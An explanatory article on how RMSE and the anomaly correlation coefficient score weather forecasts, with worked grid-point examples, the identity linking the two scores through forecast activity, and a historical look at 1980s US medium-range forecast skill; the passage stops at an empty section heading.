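# RMSE and anomaly correlation in weather forecasting: why they usually rank models alike, and what a rank-based measure adds

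## What RMSE and anomaly correlation measure

Root mean squared error (RMSE) and the anomaly correlation coefficient (ACC) are the two scores meteorologists use most often to summarize the quality of a weather forecast model. RMSE is the typical size of the forecast errors, in the units of the forecast variable, and lower is better. ACC is the correlation between forecast and observed departures from normal. A perfect forecast has an ACC of 1, and an ACC of 0 means no association. Forecasting centres use both scores to track a model over the years and compare it with others. The model with the lower RMSE usually also has the higher ACC, though there are important exceptions. Rank-based measures, a newer alternative, use only the order of the forecast values, so they measure how good a forecast could become after recalibration.

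### Forecast, analysis and lead time

A global weather model computes values such as temperature, wind and humidity on a grid of latitudes, longitudes and vertical levels. It starts from an estimate of the present state of the atmosphere and computes the same values for later times. The lead time is the interval between the start of the forecast and the time it refers to, and "medium range" covers lead times of up to about two weeks. Physics-based models solve the equations of fluid flow, while machine-learned models learn how the atmosphere evolves from decades of past weather data. Both kinds can be scored the same way, because scoring requires only the forecast values and something to check them against.

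Forecasts are usually checked against an analysis, the best estimate of the actual state of the atmosphere. Stations, balloons and satellites leave gaps, so centres fill them by combining the observations with a short forecast started earlier. ERA5, a widely used archive of these estimates from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), has hourly fields from 1940 onwards. *WeatherBench 2* (Rasp, Hoyer and colleagues, 2023), a public benchmark for global models, checks machine-learned models against ERA5 but checks HRES, ECMWF's single high-resolution forecast, against ECMWF's operational analysis. If HRES were checked against ERA5, it would already have an error at the start of the forecast. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO), the United Nations agency for weather, similarly has centres exchange scores that verify each model against its own analysis. This is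 fair, but the details of the analysis method have more influence in the tropics. *Evaluation of ECMWF forecasts* (Haiden, Janousek and colleagues, 2025) points out that a centre with smoother analyses and forecasts can get a lower RMSE there.

Models also differ in resolution, so Rasp and colleagues put every forecast on a common 1.5° global grid of about 29,000 points before computing any score.

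Headline scores are usually computed for Z500, the height at which the pressure is 500 hPa. This height is about 5.5 km, and roughly half the mass of the atmosphere lies below it. Ridges and troughs in Z500 trace the large-scale flow outside the tropics, and local terrain disturbs them much less than it disturbs wind or temperature near the ground. Some papers report geopotential instead, which is the height multiplied by the acceleration of gravity, so a height error of 10 m corresponds to a geopotential error of about 98 m²/s².

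### The formulas

Let $F_i$ be the forecast at grid point $i$, $A_i$ the analysis and $C_i$ the climatology, the long-term average for that place and time of year. The anomalies are $f_i = F_i - C_i$ and $a_i = A_i - C_i$. Each point has a weight $w_i$, because the points of a latitude–longitude grid crowd together towards the poles and an unweighted average would count the polar regions many times over. ECMWF's *Score definitions and requirements*, which sets out the WMO's standard scores, has the cosine of latitude as the weight. Rasp and colleagues use the area of the grid cell, which comes to nearly the same thing. Then

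$$\mathrm{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i w_i (F_i - A_i)^2}{\sum_i w_i}}$$

and, in its simplest form,

$$\mathrm{ACC} = \frac{\sum_i w_i f_i a_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i w_i f_i^2 \; \sum_i w_i a_i^2}}.$$

This second formula is the uncentred ACC. The centred ACC replaces $f_i$ and $a_i$ with $f_i - \bar f$ and $a_i - \bar a$, where the bars stand for weighted averages over the area. The WMO standard is the centred form, and the Japan Meteorological Agency's *Verification Indices* gives the same formula. Rasp and colleagues call their ACC a Pearson correlation, which would be centred, but the formula they print is uncentred. A reader comparing ACC values from two sources should check which form each used.

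The activity of a forecast is the root mean square size of its anomalies, $\sqrt{\sum_i w_i f_i^2 / \sum_i w_i}$, and the activity of the analysis is the same expression with $a_i$ in place of $f_i$. The amplitude ratio, $g$, is the forecast's activity divided by the analysis's. A value below 1 means the forecast is too smooth, with highs and lows weaker than the real ones.

### Five grid points by hand

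The following example uses five points on one meridian on a winter day. The heights are invented but realistic, and the weights are the cosines of latitude, rounded to one decimal place.

| Latitude | Weight | Climatology (m) | Analysis (m) | Forecast (m) | Analysis anomaly | Forecast anomaly | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 37°N | 0.8 | 5650 | 5700 | 5760 | +50 | +110 | +60 |
| 46°N | 0.7 | 5500 | 5600 | 5600 | +100 | +100 | 0 |
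| 53°N | 0.6 | 5380 | 5400 | 5430 | +20 | +50 | +30 |
| 60°N | 0.5 | 5280 | 5220 | 5260 | −60 | −20 | +40 |
| 66°N | 0.4 | 5200 | 5120 | 5130 | −80 | −70 | +10 |

The weights add up to 3.0. The squared errors, each multiplied by its weight, are 2880, 0, 540, 800 and 40, which add up to 4260. Dividing by 3.0 gives 1420, and the RMSE is the square root of that, 37.7 m.

For the uncentred ACC, the weighted products of the two anomalies add up to 14,840. The weighted squares add up to 20,340 for the forecast and 13,600 for the analysis, so

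$$\mathrm{ACC} = \frac{14{,}840}{\sqrt{20{,}340 \times 13{,}600}} = 0.89.$$

The same sums give an activity of 82 m for the forecast and 67 m for the analysis. The amplitude ratio is 1.22.

Centring changes the ACC. The average anomaly is +50 m in the forecast and +20 m in the analysis. Subtracting these averages changes the three sums to 11,840, 12,840 and 12,400, which gives a centred ACC of 0.94.

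The gap between 0.89 and 0.94 is due to the forecast's bias, which is on average 30 m too high. JMA splits the squared RMSE into the square of the mean error plus the variance of the remaining error. Here that is 1420 = 900 + 520, so the bias accounts for almost two thirds of the squared RMSE. The centred ACC excludes the bias, and would still be 0.94 if every forecast value were 300 m higher.

The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, an expert group under the WMO, warns in its online guide that a good anomaly correlation does not guarantee accurate forecasts, because the score is insensitive to bias. This is strictly true only of the centred form, and only when the bias is uniform. In the group's example of ten daily temperature forecasts, the RMSE is 3.2 °C and the climatology is 14 °C every day. The uncentred ACC is 0.90 and the centred ACC is 0.91. Adding 5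 °C to each forecast leaves the centred ACC unchanged but lowers the uncentred ACC to 0.64. Over a whole hemisphere, the average Z500 anomaly is usually small compared with the regional anomalies, so the two forms tend to be closer than in such small examples.

RMSE and ACC scores combine results from many forecasts in different ways. Rasp and colleagues use all 732 forecasts that start at 00 or 12 UTC in 2020. For RMSE, they average the squared errors over all the forecasts and then take the square root, so a few very bad forecasts can have a large effect. For ACC, they compute one correlation per forecast and then average the correlations, which gives every forecast equal weight.

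### Why climatology comes off first

In the table above, height falls from south to north in the forecast, the analysis and the climatology, so any two of these fields correlate strongly. The correlation with the analysis is 0.995 for the forecast's raw heights and 0.98 for the climatology, which contains no information about that day's weather. The seasonal cycle has the same effect over time. January is colder than July in any plausible forecast, and that alone would raise a model's correlation over the whole year. After the climatology is subtracted, a forecast of climatology has no anomalies to correlate, and its ACC is zero by convention.

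How well this works depends on the climatology. Rasp and colleagues compute theirs from ERA5 for 1990 to 2019, separately for each grid point, day of the year and time of day. An average over one calendar day would use only 30 values and be noisy, so they average over a 61-day window around the day, with weights that fall linearly to zero at the edges. This smooths the climatology but slightly flattens the seasonal cycle. They do not correct for climate change within the 30 years, so recent temperatures tend to be above the climatology in both forecast and analysis. This shared offset slightly raises the uncentred ACC.

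Some papers on machine-learned models subtract a much simpler reference, such as one time mean per grid point over the whole data set, or the average of a single year. Neither removes the seasonal cycle. Suppose the annual mean in the example were 150 m above the winter climatology at all five points. The forecast and analysis would then share a large negative anomaly relative to the annual mean, and the uncentred ACC would rise from 0.89 to 0.98, even though the forecast and its RMSE of 37.7 m would be unchanged. Centring removes a seasonal offset only if it is the same everywhere, and real seasonal cycles are larger in some places than in others. A single year's average also includes that year's unusual weather, which then appears with the opposite sign in the anomalies of every other year. ACC values from papers with different climatologies are therefore not comparable, and the choice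 of climatology can even change which of two models ranks first.

In 2011 the WMO revised its verification procedures. According to ECMWF (2011), all centres were to use a common climatology for ACC, from ERA-Interim, the archive that preceded ERA5. The revision also refined the verification grid from 2.5° to 1.5° and added scores for forecast activity. Even so, descriptions of the climatology ECMWF uses still differ. Haiden and colleagues give ERA-Interim as the reference for ECMWF's anomalies, whereas the centre's user guide describes a model climate built from forecasts that ECMWF reran for the past 20 years.

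### Which scores make the headlines

The WMO's standard verification requires both RMSE and the centred ACC for fields such as Z500 when a centre checks its forecasts against analyses. But ECMWF defined two primary and six supplementary headline scores for its 2016–2025 strategy, and none of them is RMSE. The first primary score is the lead time at which the ACC of HRES forecasts of Z500 drops to 80% in the northern hemisphere outside the tropics. The second applies to probability forecasts of temperature at 850 hPa, about 1.5 km up. The supplementary scores include ones for precipitation, wind, temperature near the ground and the position of tropical cyclones.

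ECMWF still lists the northern ACC as a primary headline score in the user guide for the version of its forecasting system introduced in May 2026. The score is now listed for the "ensemble control forecast" instead of HRES, but only the label has changed, because the two forecasts have been identical since November 2024.

WeatherBench 2 instead lists RMSE in its headline table for every single-valued forecast except precipitation, which has its own score. It defines ACC but leaves it out of that table, so someone who reads only the two institutions' headline tables will see a different score in each.

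Haiden and colleagues call RMSE a complementary measure, and their report for 2025 shows why a centre might want it. The lead time at which ACC drops to 80% stayed high but did not clearly improve over the year, while the 12-month average RMSE of six-day Z500 forecasts reached its lowest value on record in both hemispheres. This is weak evidence that the scores conflict, because they were compared at different lead times and Haiden and colleagues attribute the flat ACC curve partly to natural variation between years.

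Activity is rarely reported prominently, but developers monitor it. In May 2026 ECMWF released a new version of AIFS Single, its machine-learned forecast model. Chantry, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in *Adapting the AIFS for 50r1* that the new version has more activity than the old one, meaning it smooths less, and scores slightly worse on RMSE and ACC as a result. They still consider its forecasts more useful. Haiden (2026), in *Medium-range forecast skill of 2m temperature in the IFS and AIFS*, uses activity to scale errors, dividing RMSE by the activity of the analysis so that a region with changeable weather does not look badly forecast merely because its temperatures vary more.

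### The 0.6 rule

By a common rule of thumb, a forecast stops being useful when its ACC falls below 0.6. ECMWF makes a narrower claim in its user guide, that below 0.6 the positioning of synoptic-scale features "ceases to have value for forecasting purposes". Synoptic-scale features are the highs, lows and fronts on an ordinary weather map, typically a thousand kilometres or more across. The threshold comes from experience, not theory. Forecasters found that at about this level the largest patterns on the forecast map no longer matched the real ones well enough to be useful. The value is still sensible, because a forecast with realistic activity has an RMSE no better than that of climatology when its ACC drops to 0.5.

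By this rule, ECMWF's control forecast is typically useful until day 8 or 9. The ensemble mean, the average of many forecasts from slightly different starting states, stays useful until about day 10. For Z500, it has the same ACC on day 9 as an individual member of the ensemble has on day 7. Part of that gain comes from averaging away the smaller features that differ between forecasts, so an ensemble mean with an ACC of 0.6 is a much smoother map than a single forecast with the same ACC.

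The rule does not cover rain at a particular place, or a storm too small to show in Z500. Nothing abrupt happens at 0.6, and centres also report stricter thresholds. The US centre NCEP charts how many days the ACC of its 500 hPa heights takes to fall to 0.8 and to 0.6, and ECMWF's headline score uses only 0.8.

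## Two forecasts compared by hand, and when the scores must agree

Suppose a second model issues a forecast for the same five grid points on the same winter day. Its map is smoother than the original forecast's, with weaker highs and lows.

| Latitude | Weight | Analysis anomaly (m) | Original forecast anomaly | Original forecast error | Smoother forecast anomaly | Smoother forecast error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
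| 37°N | 0.8 | +50 | +110 | +60 | +10 | −40 |
| 46°N | 0.7 | +100 | +100 | 0 | +70 | −30 |
| 53°N | 0.6 | +20 | +50 | +30 | +50 | +30 |
| 60°N | 0.5 | −60 | −20 | +40 | −50 | +10 |
| 66°N | 0.4 | −80 | −70 | +10 | −20 | +60 |

The weighted squared errors of the smoother forecast add up to 3940. Dividing by 3.0 and taking the square root gives an RMSE of 36.2 m. The weighted products of its anomalies with those of the analysis add up to 8040, and the weighted squares of its anomalies add up to 6420, so its uncentred ACC is 0.86. The smoother forecast therefore has a better RMSE but a worse ACC than the original forecast, which had an RMSE of 37.7 m and an ACC of 0.89.

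The two forecasts differ most in activity. The analysis has an activity of 67 m, the original forecast 82 m (g = 1.22) and the smoother forecast 46 m (g = 0.69). Some short algebra shows how activity can make the two scores disagree, and by how much.

### The equation that links the scores

Climatology cancels out of a forecast error. If the forecast is 60 m above climatology and the analysis is 20 m above it, the error is 40 m whatever the climatology is. In symbols, $F_i - A_i = f_i - a_i$, and squaring both sides gives

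$$(F_i - A_i)^2 = f_i^2 + a_i^2 - 2 f_i a_i .$$

Now take the weighted average over all grid points. The left side becomes the squared RMSE. On the right, the average of $f_i^2$ is the square of the forecast's activity, $A_f$, and the average of $a_i^2$ is the square of the analysis's activity, $A_a$. The average of $f_i a_i$ equals $A_f A_a \,\mathrm{ACC}$, because the uncentred ACC is that average divided by the two activities. So

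$$\mathrm{RMSE}^2 = A_f^2 + A_a^2 - 2 A_f A_a \,\mathrm{ACC}.$$

For the smoother forecast this is 2140 + 4533 − 5360 = 1313, and the square root is 36.2 m, as before. The equation is exact if all four quantities are computed with the same points, dates and weights. It needs no assumption about the weather or how the errors vary.

As ECMWF (2015) notes in an earlier edition of its user guide, this is the law of cosines. Climatology, forecast and analysis are the corners of a triangle. The sides that meet at climatology have lengths $A_f$ and $A_a$, the third side is the RMSE, and the cosine of the angle at climatology is the ACC. In the example, the smoother forecast is 31° away from the direction of the analysis, slightly worse than the original forecast's 27°, but the original overshoots and ends up further from the analysis.

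The equation also works on real averages. *An evaluation of recent performance of ECMWF's forecasts* (Thorpe et al., 2013) gives a typical activity of 94 m and a typical RMSE of 53 m for six-day HRES forecasts of Z500 in the northern extratropics. If forecast and analysis are equally active, the equation reduces to $\mathrm{ACC} = 1 - \mathrm{RMSE}^2/(2A_a^2)$, which gives 0.84, compared with a reported ACC of 0.83. For an older, fixed version of the ECMWF model, the RMSE is 62 m and the equation gives 0.78, the same as the reported ACC. A small mismatch is expected because these are rounded 12-month averages and HRES was slightly less active than the analysis.

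### When the scores must agree

Dividing the equation by $A_a^2$ gives a squared error with no units:

$$\frac{\mathrm{RMSE}^2}{A_a^2} = 1 + g^2 - 2g\,\mathrm{ACC}.$$

If several models forecast the same dates and are verified against the same analysis, $A_a$ is the same for all of them. Their RMSEs can then differ only if their ACC or g differs.

The two scores can disagree when comparing different periods. ECMWF notes that strongly anomalous flow, such as a persistent blocking high, can produce both a high ACC and a high RMSE. With g = 1, a month with an activity of 120 m and an ACC of 0.85 has an RMSE of 66 m, while a quieter month with an activity of 70 m and an ACC of 0.75 has an RMSE of 49 m. Even a single model can therefore have a better ACC in the active month and a better RMSE in the quiet one. Such changes in activity made ECMWF's scores harder to interpret between 2009 and 2013.

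For models on equal terms, it helps to rearrange the right-hand side:

$$1 + g^2 - 2g\,\mathrm{ACC} = (1 - \mathrm{ACC}^2) + (g - \mathrm{ACC})^2 .$$

The term $1 - \mathrm{ACC}^2$ depends only on how well the anomaly patterns match. The term $(g - \mathrm{ACC})^2$ penalizes the wrong amplitude and is zero when g equals the ACC. *Skill scores and correlation coefficients in model verification* (Murphy and Epstein, 1989) splits a skill score in a similar way.

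RMSE and ACC must rank two models alike in two cases. In the first, the models have the same g. Their scaled squared errors then differ by 2g times the difference in ACC, so the model with the higher ACC has the lower RMSE. In the second, each model has its own best amplitude, g = ACC. The penalty then disappears and the scaled squared error is $1 - \mathrm{ACC}^2$, so a higher ACC again means a lower RMSE, as long as the ACCs are positive. If a model's ACC is negative, damping reduces its error most by shrinking the anomalies to zero, which turns the forecast into climatology.

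The scores can disagree only if the model with the higher ACC has an amplitude further from its own ACC than the other model's amplitude is from its ACC. In the five-point example, this gap is 0.33 for the original forecast (1.22 against 0.89) and 0.17 for the smoother one (0.69 against 0.86). Squared, the gaps are 0.11 and 0.03, and the difference between these squares outweighs the benefit of the original forecast's higher ACC.

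A good physics-based model keeps g near 1 because it simulates an atmosphere with realistic highs and lows. Machine-learned models often come close to g = ACC instead, because developers usually train them to minimise mean squared error. *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting* (Subich, Husain and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for anything only partly predictable, this error is smallest when the amplitude ratio equals the correlation. The team followed a version of GraphCast, Google DeepMind's machine-learned model, through its training. For temperature features about 400 km across, the amplitude ratio and the correlation soon settled close to each other, then rose together as the model learned to predict these features.

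So two physics-based models will usually get the same ranking from both scores, and so will two models trained on squared error. Comparing a physics-based model with one trained on squared error is riskier. Subich and colleagues warn that better-tuned smoothing may pass for forecast skill in benchmarks such as WeatherBench 2, even after all models are put on a coarse grid.

A reader who knows g can check for this. *Learning to Advect* (2026), which presents a machine-learned weather model, gives g − 1, the relative difference between the activity of its forecasts and that of ERA5. *Deep Learning Weather Models for Subregional Ocean Forecasting* (2025) uses the ratio itself, which it calls relative activity, but subtracts the mean anomaly before computing each activity.

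### How far they can disagree

Take a full-amplitude model with g = 1 and an ACC of r. Its scaled squared error is 2 − 2r. Its rival has a lower ACC, s, but the best possible amplitude for that ACC, so its scaled squared error is 1 − s². The rival has the lower RMSE if

$$1 - s^2 < 2 - 2r, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad s > \sqrt{2r - 1}.$$

No other amplitude would let the rival do better, so this is the limit of disagreement for a full-amplitude model.

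| ACC of the full-amplitude model | ACC the damped model must exceed | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.9798 | 0.0002 |
| 0.90 | 0.894 | 0.006 |
| 0.80 | 0.775 | 0.025 |
| 0.60 | 0.447 | 0.15 |

For high correlations the gap is roughly (1 − r)²/2, so it shrinks much faster than 1 − r as r approaches 1. In the first days of a forecast, when the ACC of Z500 is close to 1, the two scores can rank models differently only if the models are nearly tied. At an ACC of 0.8, the level in ECMWF's headline score, damping can make up for a real difference in skill, and at 0.6 for a very large one. Once the full-amplitude model's ACC has dropped to 0.5, any damped model with a positive ACC and the right amplitude has a lower RMSE.

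The table shows an extreme case, and models usually differ less in amplitude. A rival that is 5% less active than the analysis can have an ACC about 0.009 lower than the other model's at r = 0.8, or 0.02 lower at r = 0.6, before it loses its advantage in RMSE. At r = 0.98 it has no advantage even with an equal ACC, because the best amplitude is 0.98 and a model at 0.95 is too smooth. The ACC gap can be larger when a model is too active. A model with an ACC of 0.9 that is 10% too active can rank behind a damped model on RMSE even if the damped model's ACC is about 0.02 lower, compared with 0.006 if the first model had the correct activity.

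Here is a reversal at the long range. A full-amplitude model has an ACC of 0.62, and a smoother model has an ACC of 0.60 and g = 0.7. Then

$$\text{full amplitude: } \sqrt{1 + 1 - 1.24} = 0.87, \qquad \text{smoother: } \sqrt{1 + 0.49 - 0.84} = 0.81,$$

both in units of $A_a$. With an activity of 94 m, the RMSEs are 82 m and 76 m. The smoother model is 6 m better on RMSE despite the weaker correlation. But anyone could multiply the anomalies of the full-amplitude model by 0.62. That would leave its ACC unchanged and cut its RMSE to 74 m, below what the smoother model could reach with any rescaling. The lead on RMSE came from amplitude alone.

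Meteorologists disagree about whether this is a fault in RMSE. Yang (2012), in *Misrepresentation of Model Performance by Root-Mean-Squared Errors*, argues that RMSE is a fair measure only when the correlation is 1 or very close to it, and that dividing by the variance of the analysis does not fix the problem. NCEP's *RMSE decomposition*, a set of slides with the same argument, has a table that shows why. At a correlation of 0.6, a forecast with the correct activity has a scaled squared error of 0.80, while one with only 60% of that activity has a lower error of 0.64. The slides advise against using RMSE for extended-range and seasonal forecasts.

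ECMWF is more lenient about damping. It treats low activity as a defect in a weather model but an advantage in a finished forecast for a user who wants one number. That seems right, because a user who wants small squared errors does better with the damped value, while a forecaster looking for storms, or a centre building an ensemble, needs members with realistic storms. In the same guide, ECMWF warns about picking a "member of the day" from an ensemble at long range, because choosing by RMSE favours members close to climatology, while choosing by ACC may favour more anomalous ones.

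Smoothing can improve the ACC as well as the RMSE. Multiplying all anomalies by the same positive factor leaves the ACC unchanged, but real smoothing removes small features and leaves large ones. Suppose large-scale patterns make up 90% of the variance in both forecast and analysis and correlate at 0.8, while small features make up the other 10% and correlate at only 0.1. The ACC is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.73, and the RMSE is 0.73 $A_a$. Deleting the small features from the forecast raises the ACC to 0.76 and lowers the RMSE to 0.68 $A_a$, even though the forecast then contains less information.

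### Climatology and saturation

A forecast of climatology has no anomalies, so g = 0 and its RMSE is $A_a$. For a full-amplitude model, the scaled squared error is 2(1 − ACC), which equals 1 when the ACC is 0.5. When the ACC is below 0.5, the model has a larger RMSE than climatology. ECMWF notes that people can find climatological averages in tourist brochures, so a single-valued forecast for the public should at least beat them.

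The 0.5 threshold applies only when g = 1. In general, a forecast has the same error as climatology when its ACC is g/2. The smoother model in the reversal above, with g = 0.7, would have a smaller error than climatology until its ACC fell to 0.35.

As a forecast loses all connection with the real weather, its ACC approaches 0. At full amplitude, its RMSE levels off at √2 $A_a$, 41% above the error of climatology, because the forecast has become an arbitrary weather map for the season, and it and the analysis each differ from climatology by $A_a$ in unrelated directions. ECMWF's *Forecast Error Growth* describes this ceiling as the typical difference between two randomly chosen atmospheric states, and adds that modified forecasts level off lower. A model that always has its best amplitude levels off at $A_a$, because its forecast is by then climatology.

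The same arithmetic explains the "double penalty" for a misplaced weather system, where a forecast has one error where the system is missing and another where it is wrongly placed. For a regular train of waves with the right amplitude, the ACC is the cosine of the phase error. It falls to 0.5 at 60°, a sixth of a wavelength, and beyond that the forecast has a higher RMSE than one with no waves. For waves 6000 km long, this happens when they are more than 1000 km out of place. The ACC stays positive until the displacement reaches a quarter of a wavelength. ECMWF's 2015 guide gives half a wavelength as the point beyond which both scores are worse than for no wave, but that is far too large for a regular wave train.

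### What loosens the link in practice

Published scores often fail to satisfy the equation exactly, because centres and papers compute the two scores in ways that do not match.

**Mean bias.** The equation uses the uncentred ACC, whereas the WMO standard is the centred form. With centred quantities, the squared mean error becomes a separate term, as in NCEP's version:

$$\mathrm{RMSE}^2 = (\bar F - \bar A)^2 + \sigma_f^2 + \sigma_a^2 - 2\sigma_f\sigma_a R,$$

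where $\sigma_f$ and $\sigma_a$ are the standard deviations of the anomalies and R is the centred ACC. The smoother five-point forecast has a bias of only −2 m, so its squared error splits into 4 from bias and 1309 from pattern, against 900 and 520 for the original. Its centred ACC is 0.85, against 0.94. The original forecast thus has much the better pattern, and its bias alone puts it behind on RMSE. Subtracting 30 m everywhere would lower its RMSE from 37.7 m to 22.8 m and put it ahead on both scores. According to ECMWF, such systematic errors matter most at short range, when the other errors are still small. Near-ties in correlation are common there too, so bias can easily decide the RMSE ranking.

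The equation holds for a single date, and for many dates if both scores pool their sums before any division or square root. It may not hold if the ACC is an average of daily values while the RMSE pools squared errors, as in WeatherBench 2. The next example compares two models with g = 1 on a calm date and an active one.

| | ACC, calm date (activity 60 m) | ACC, active date (activity 120 m) | Average ACC | Pooled ACC | Pooled RMSE |
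|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 58 m |
| Model Q | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 53 m |

Model P has the higher average ACC and Model Q the lower RMSE, even though both have the correct amplitude on both dates. The active date dominates the squared errors but counts for only half of the average ACC. Pooling the ACC over both dates, as the RMSE already is, gives the active date more weight, and the two scores then rank the models the same way.

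Papers differ in whether they pool each score over start dates or average it. *GraphCast* (2022) averages the ACCs from each start date, as WeatherBench 2 does. *ClimODE* (2024), which describes a model built from neural differential equations, pools the ACC but averages each date's RMSE. *One2N* (2026), on high-resolution machine-learned forecasts, averages both scores over start dates.

Whether the square root is taken before or after averaging over dates can by itself change a ranking. A model with errors of 30 m and 70 m on two dates has an average RMSE of 50 m and a pooled RMSE of 54 m. A model with an error of 51 m on both dates ranks behind it by the average and ahead of it by the pooled score. Rasp and colleagues tried both methods and found differences of less than 2% on average, but leading models can also be within 2% of each other.

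If each model is scored against its own centre's analysis, $A_a$ can differ between models. Suppose one centre's analysis has an activity of 94 m and its model has an ACC of 0.80, while another centre's smoother analysis has an activity of 91 m and its model has an ACC of 0.79. With g = 1 for both, the RMSEs are 59.5 m and 59.0 m, so the second model has the lower RMSE despite its lower ACC.

NCEP tested how the choice of analysis affects the scores of two versions of its global model. It first checked each version against its own analysis, then checked both against the average of the two analyses. The choice changed the RMSE of winds markedly and the RMSE of heights and temperatures less. It hardly changed the ACC, except for winds at the very start of the forecast. NCEP recommends using a common analysis to compare models. A common analysis still contains errors, but if these are unrelated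 to the forecast errors, they add the same amount to every model's squared error and don't change the ranking.

Changing the climatology can reorder models on ACC but doesn't affect their RMSEs. *GraphCast* uses a climatology from 1993 to 2016, and *One2N* uses one from ECMWF analyses for 2016 to 2020. Both vary with the time of year, so subtracting them removes most of the seasonal cycle. *ClimODE* uses a single time mean at each grid point, so its anomalies keep the seasonal cycle.

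To see what this can do, return to the full-amplitude model with an ACC of 0.62 and the smoother model with an ACC of 0.60. Let the new climatology leave a seasonal offset in both forecasts and in the analysis, as large as the weather anomalies and unrelated to them. In units of $A_a^2$, the offset adds 1 to each squared activity and 1 to each average product:

$$\text{full amplitude: } \frac{0.62 + 1}{\sqrt{2 \times 2}} = 0.81, \qquad \text{smoother: } \frac{0.42 + 1}{\sqrt{1.49 \times 2}} = 0.82.$$

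The smoother model now has the higher ACC, although neither forecast has changed and the RMSEs are still 0.87 and 0.81 $A_a$. The shared offset brings both amplitude ratios closer to 1, and the ACC ranking moves towards the RMSE ranking. An offset half as large as the weather anomalies is enough to make the two models' ACCs equal, and for temperature over the northern continents the seasonal cycle is far larger than that.

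## US medium-range forecasts examined in 1989

In the late 1980s the US National Meteorological Center, the forerunner of today's NCEP, ran a global model called the medium range forecast (MRF) model out to ten days. Murphy and Epstein compared the actual and potential skill of a small sample of its height forecasts at lead times from 1 to 10 days. Actual skill is how much smaller the forecast's squared error is than that of climatology. Potential skill is how much smaller it could have been, given the ACC. After about four days the actual skill was considerably below the potential skill, mainly because the forecast highs and lows were too strong given how poorly the model could predict their positions.

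### Four terms in one skill score

The skill score is one minus the squared RMSE of the forecast divided by the squared RMSE of climatology. It is 1 for a perfect forecast, 0 for one no better than climatology, and negative for one that is worse. If there is no mean bias, the identity in the previous section turns it into

$$\text{skill} = \mathrm{ACC}^2 - (\mathrm{ACC} - g)^2 .$$

The first term is the potential skill, which a forecast reaches when its amplitude is optimal (g = ACC). Potential skill is 0.64 for an ACC of 0.8 and 0.36 for an ACC of 0.6.

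Murphy and Epstein call the second term conditional bias, because the error depends on what the model forecast. Suppose a model has g = 1 and an ACC of 0.6. Where it forecast an anomaly of +100 m, a straight-line fit of analysis to forecast puts the average anomaly that followed at 100 × ACC/g, or +60 m. Where it forecast −100 m, the average was −60 m. The forecast ridges are therefore too high and the troughs too deep on average, but these errors cancel over the whole map, so checking the mean bias does not reveal them.

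The full decomposition uses the centred ACC, written R, and has two more terms:

$$\text{skill} = \frac{R^2 - (R - g)^2 - (b/\sigma_a)^2 + (\bar a/\sigma_a)^2}{1 + (\bar a/\sigma_a)^2}.$$

Here $\sigma_a$ is the standard deviation of the analysis anomalies, $g$ is the ratio of the forecast's standard deviation to $\sigma_a$, and $b$ is the mean bias. Murphy and Epstein call the mean bias unconditional because it does not depend on what the model forecasts. The average analysis anomaly, $\bar a$, is the difference between the climate of the period under study and the historical climatology. In an unusually warm season, $\bar a$ is large and the historical average is a poor forecast, so any imperfect model gets a higher skill score against it.

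The original five-point forecast was 30 m too high on average. Its numerator is 0.880 − 0.006 − 0.218 + 0.097 = 0.753, and dividing by 1.097 gives a skill of 0.69. Calculating skill directly from the squared errors gives the same value (1 − 1420/4533). Mean bias accounts for nearly all of the lost skill. The short two-term formula with the uncentred ACC also gives 0.69, but it includes the mean bias in the ACC and g instead of showing it as a separate term.

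The decomposition is still in official use for seasonal forecasts. The WMO's *Standardized Verification System (SVS) for Long-Range Forecasts (LRF)* requires centres to supply the correlation, amplitude and bias terms at each grid point, so that regional and local forecasters can see what to adjust. Under the standard, these terms should preferably come from raw rather than calibrated forecasts, so that the errors remain visible. climpred, a Python package for verifying climate predictions, includes a shorter version without the climatology term.

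### Skill lost between day 4 and day 10

A small sample is weak evidence for a turning point at day four, but Hirano (1991) provides a longer record of the same model. *Medium Range Forecast Model 500MB Forecast Skill Levels* tabulates ACC and the ratio of the model's RMSE to climatology's for every season from 1982 to 1990. The scores cover latitudes from 20° to 80° and only broad patterns, with at most 12 waves around the globe. The first three columns of the next table are Hirano's values for the northern winter of 1988. Squaring the ACC gives the potential skill, and subtracting the squared ratio from 1 gives the actual skill.

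| Day | ACC | RMSE relative to climatology | Potential skill | Actual skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.99 | 0.17 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| 6 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| 8 | 0.43 | 1.03 | 0.18 | −0.06 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 1.14 | 0.09 | −0.30 |

Up to day 4 the two kinds of skill are almost equal, and then they separate quickly, much as Murphy and Epstein found.

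On day 10 the loss is 0.09 + 0.30 = 0.39. If none of it is mean bias, then (g − 0.30)² = 0.39 and g = 0.92. In that case, the model's highs and lows still had more than 90% of their real strength, although the correlation had dropped to 0.30. On average, a forecast anomaly of +100 m was followed by an observed anomaly of about +33 m. Cutting every forecast anomaly to about a third of its size would have lowered g to 0.30 and raised the skill to 0.09. Without any new information about the weather, the RMSE would have gone from 14% above climatology's to 5% below it.

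The same calculation for the other days from day 4 onwards gives g between 0.91 and 0.95. The model's amplitude hardly changed while its correlation fell sharply. Hirano's figures don't distinguish conditional bias from mean bias, so these values of g are upper limits. Murphy and Epstein did separate the two and found that conditional bias was the main cause.

In another case, both scores showed that the model had improved, but by different amounts. Between the winters of 1984 and 1988, the northern ACC on day 5 rose from 0.61 to 0.72, which raised the potential skill from 0.37 to 0.52. Actual skill rose about twice as much, from 0.15 to 0.47. A little over half of that gain came from smaller amplitude and bias errors, which the ACC does not measure. Hirano found that between 1982 and 1990, northern summer forecasts came to keep their ACC above 0.6 for 1.4 days longer and their RMSE below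 climatology's for 2.8 days longer.

In response to the 1989 argument, Hirano also tabulated potential skill. The ACC of northern winter forecasts by then stayed above 0.6 for 7.2 days, and Hirano commented that a seven-day forecast might be somewhat useful, but probably not "at a 60% level of perfection".

### Whether to damp the forecast

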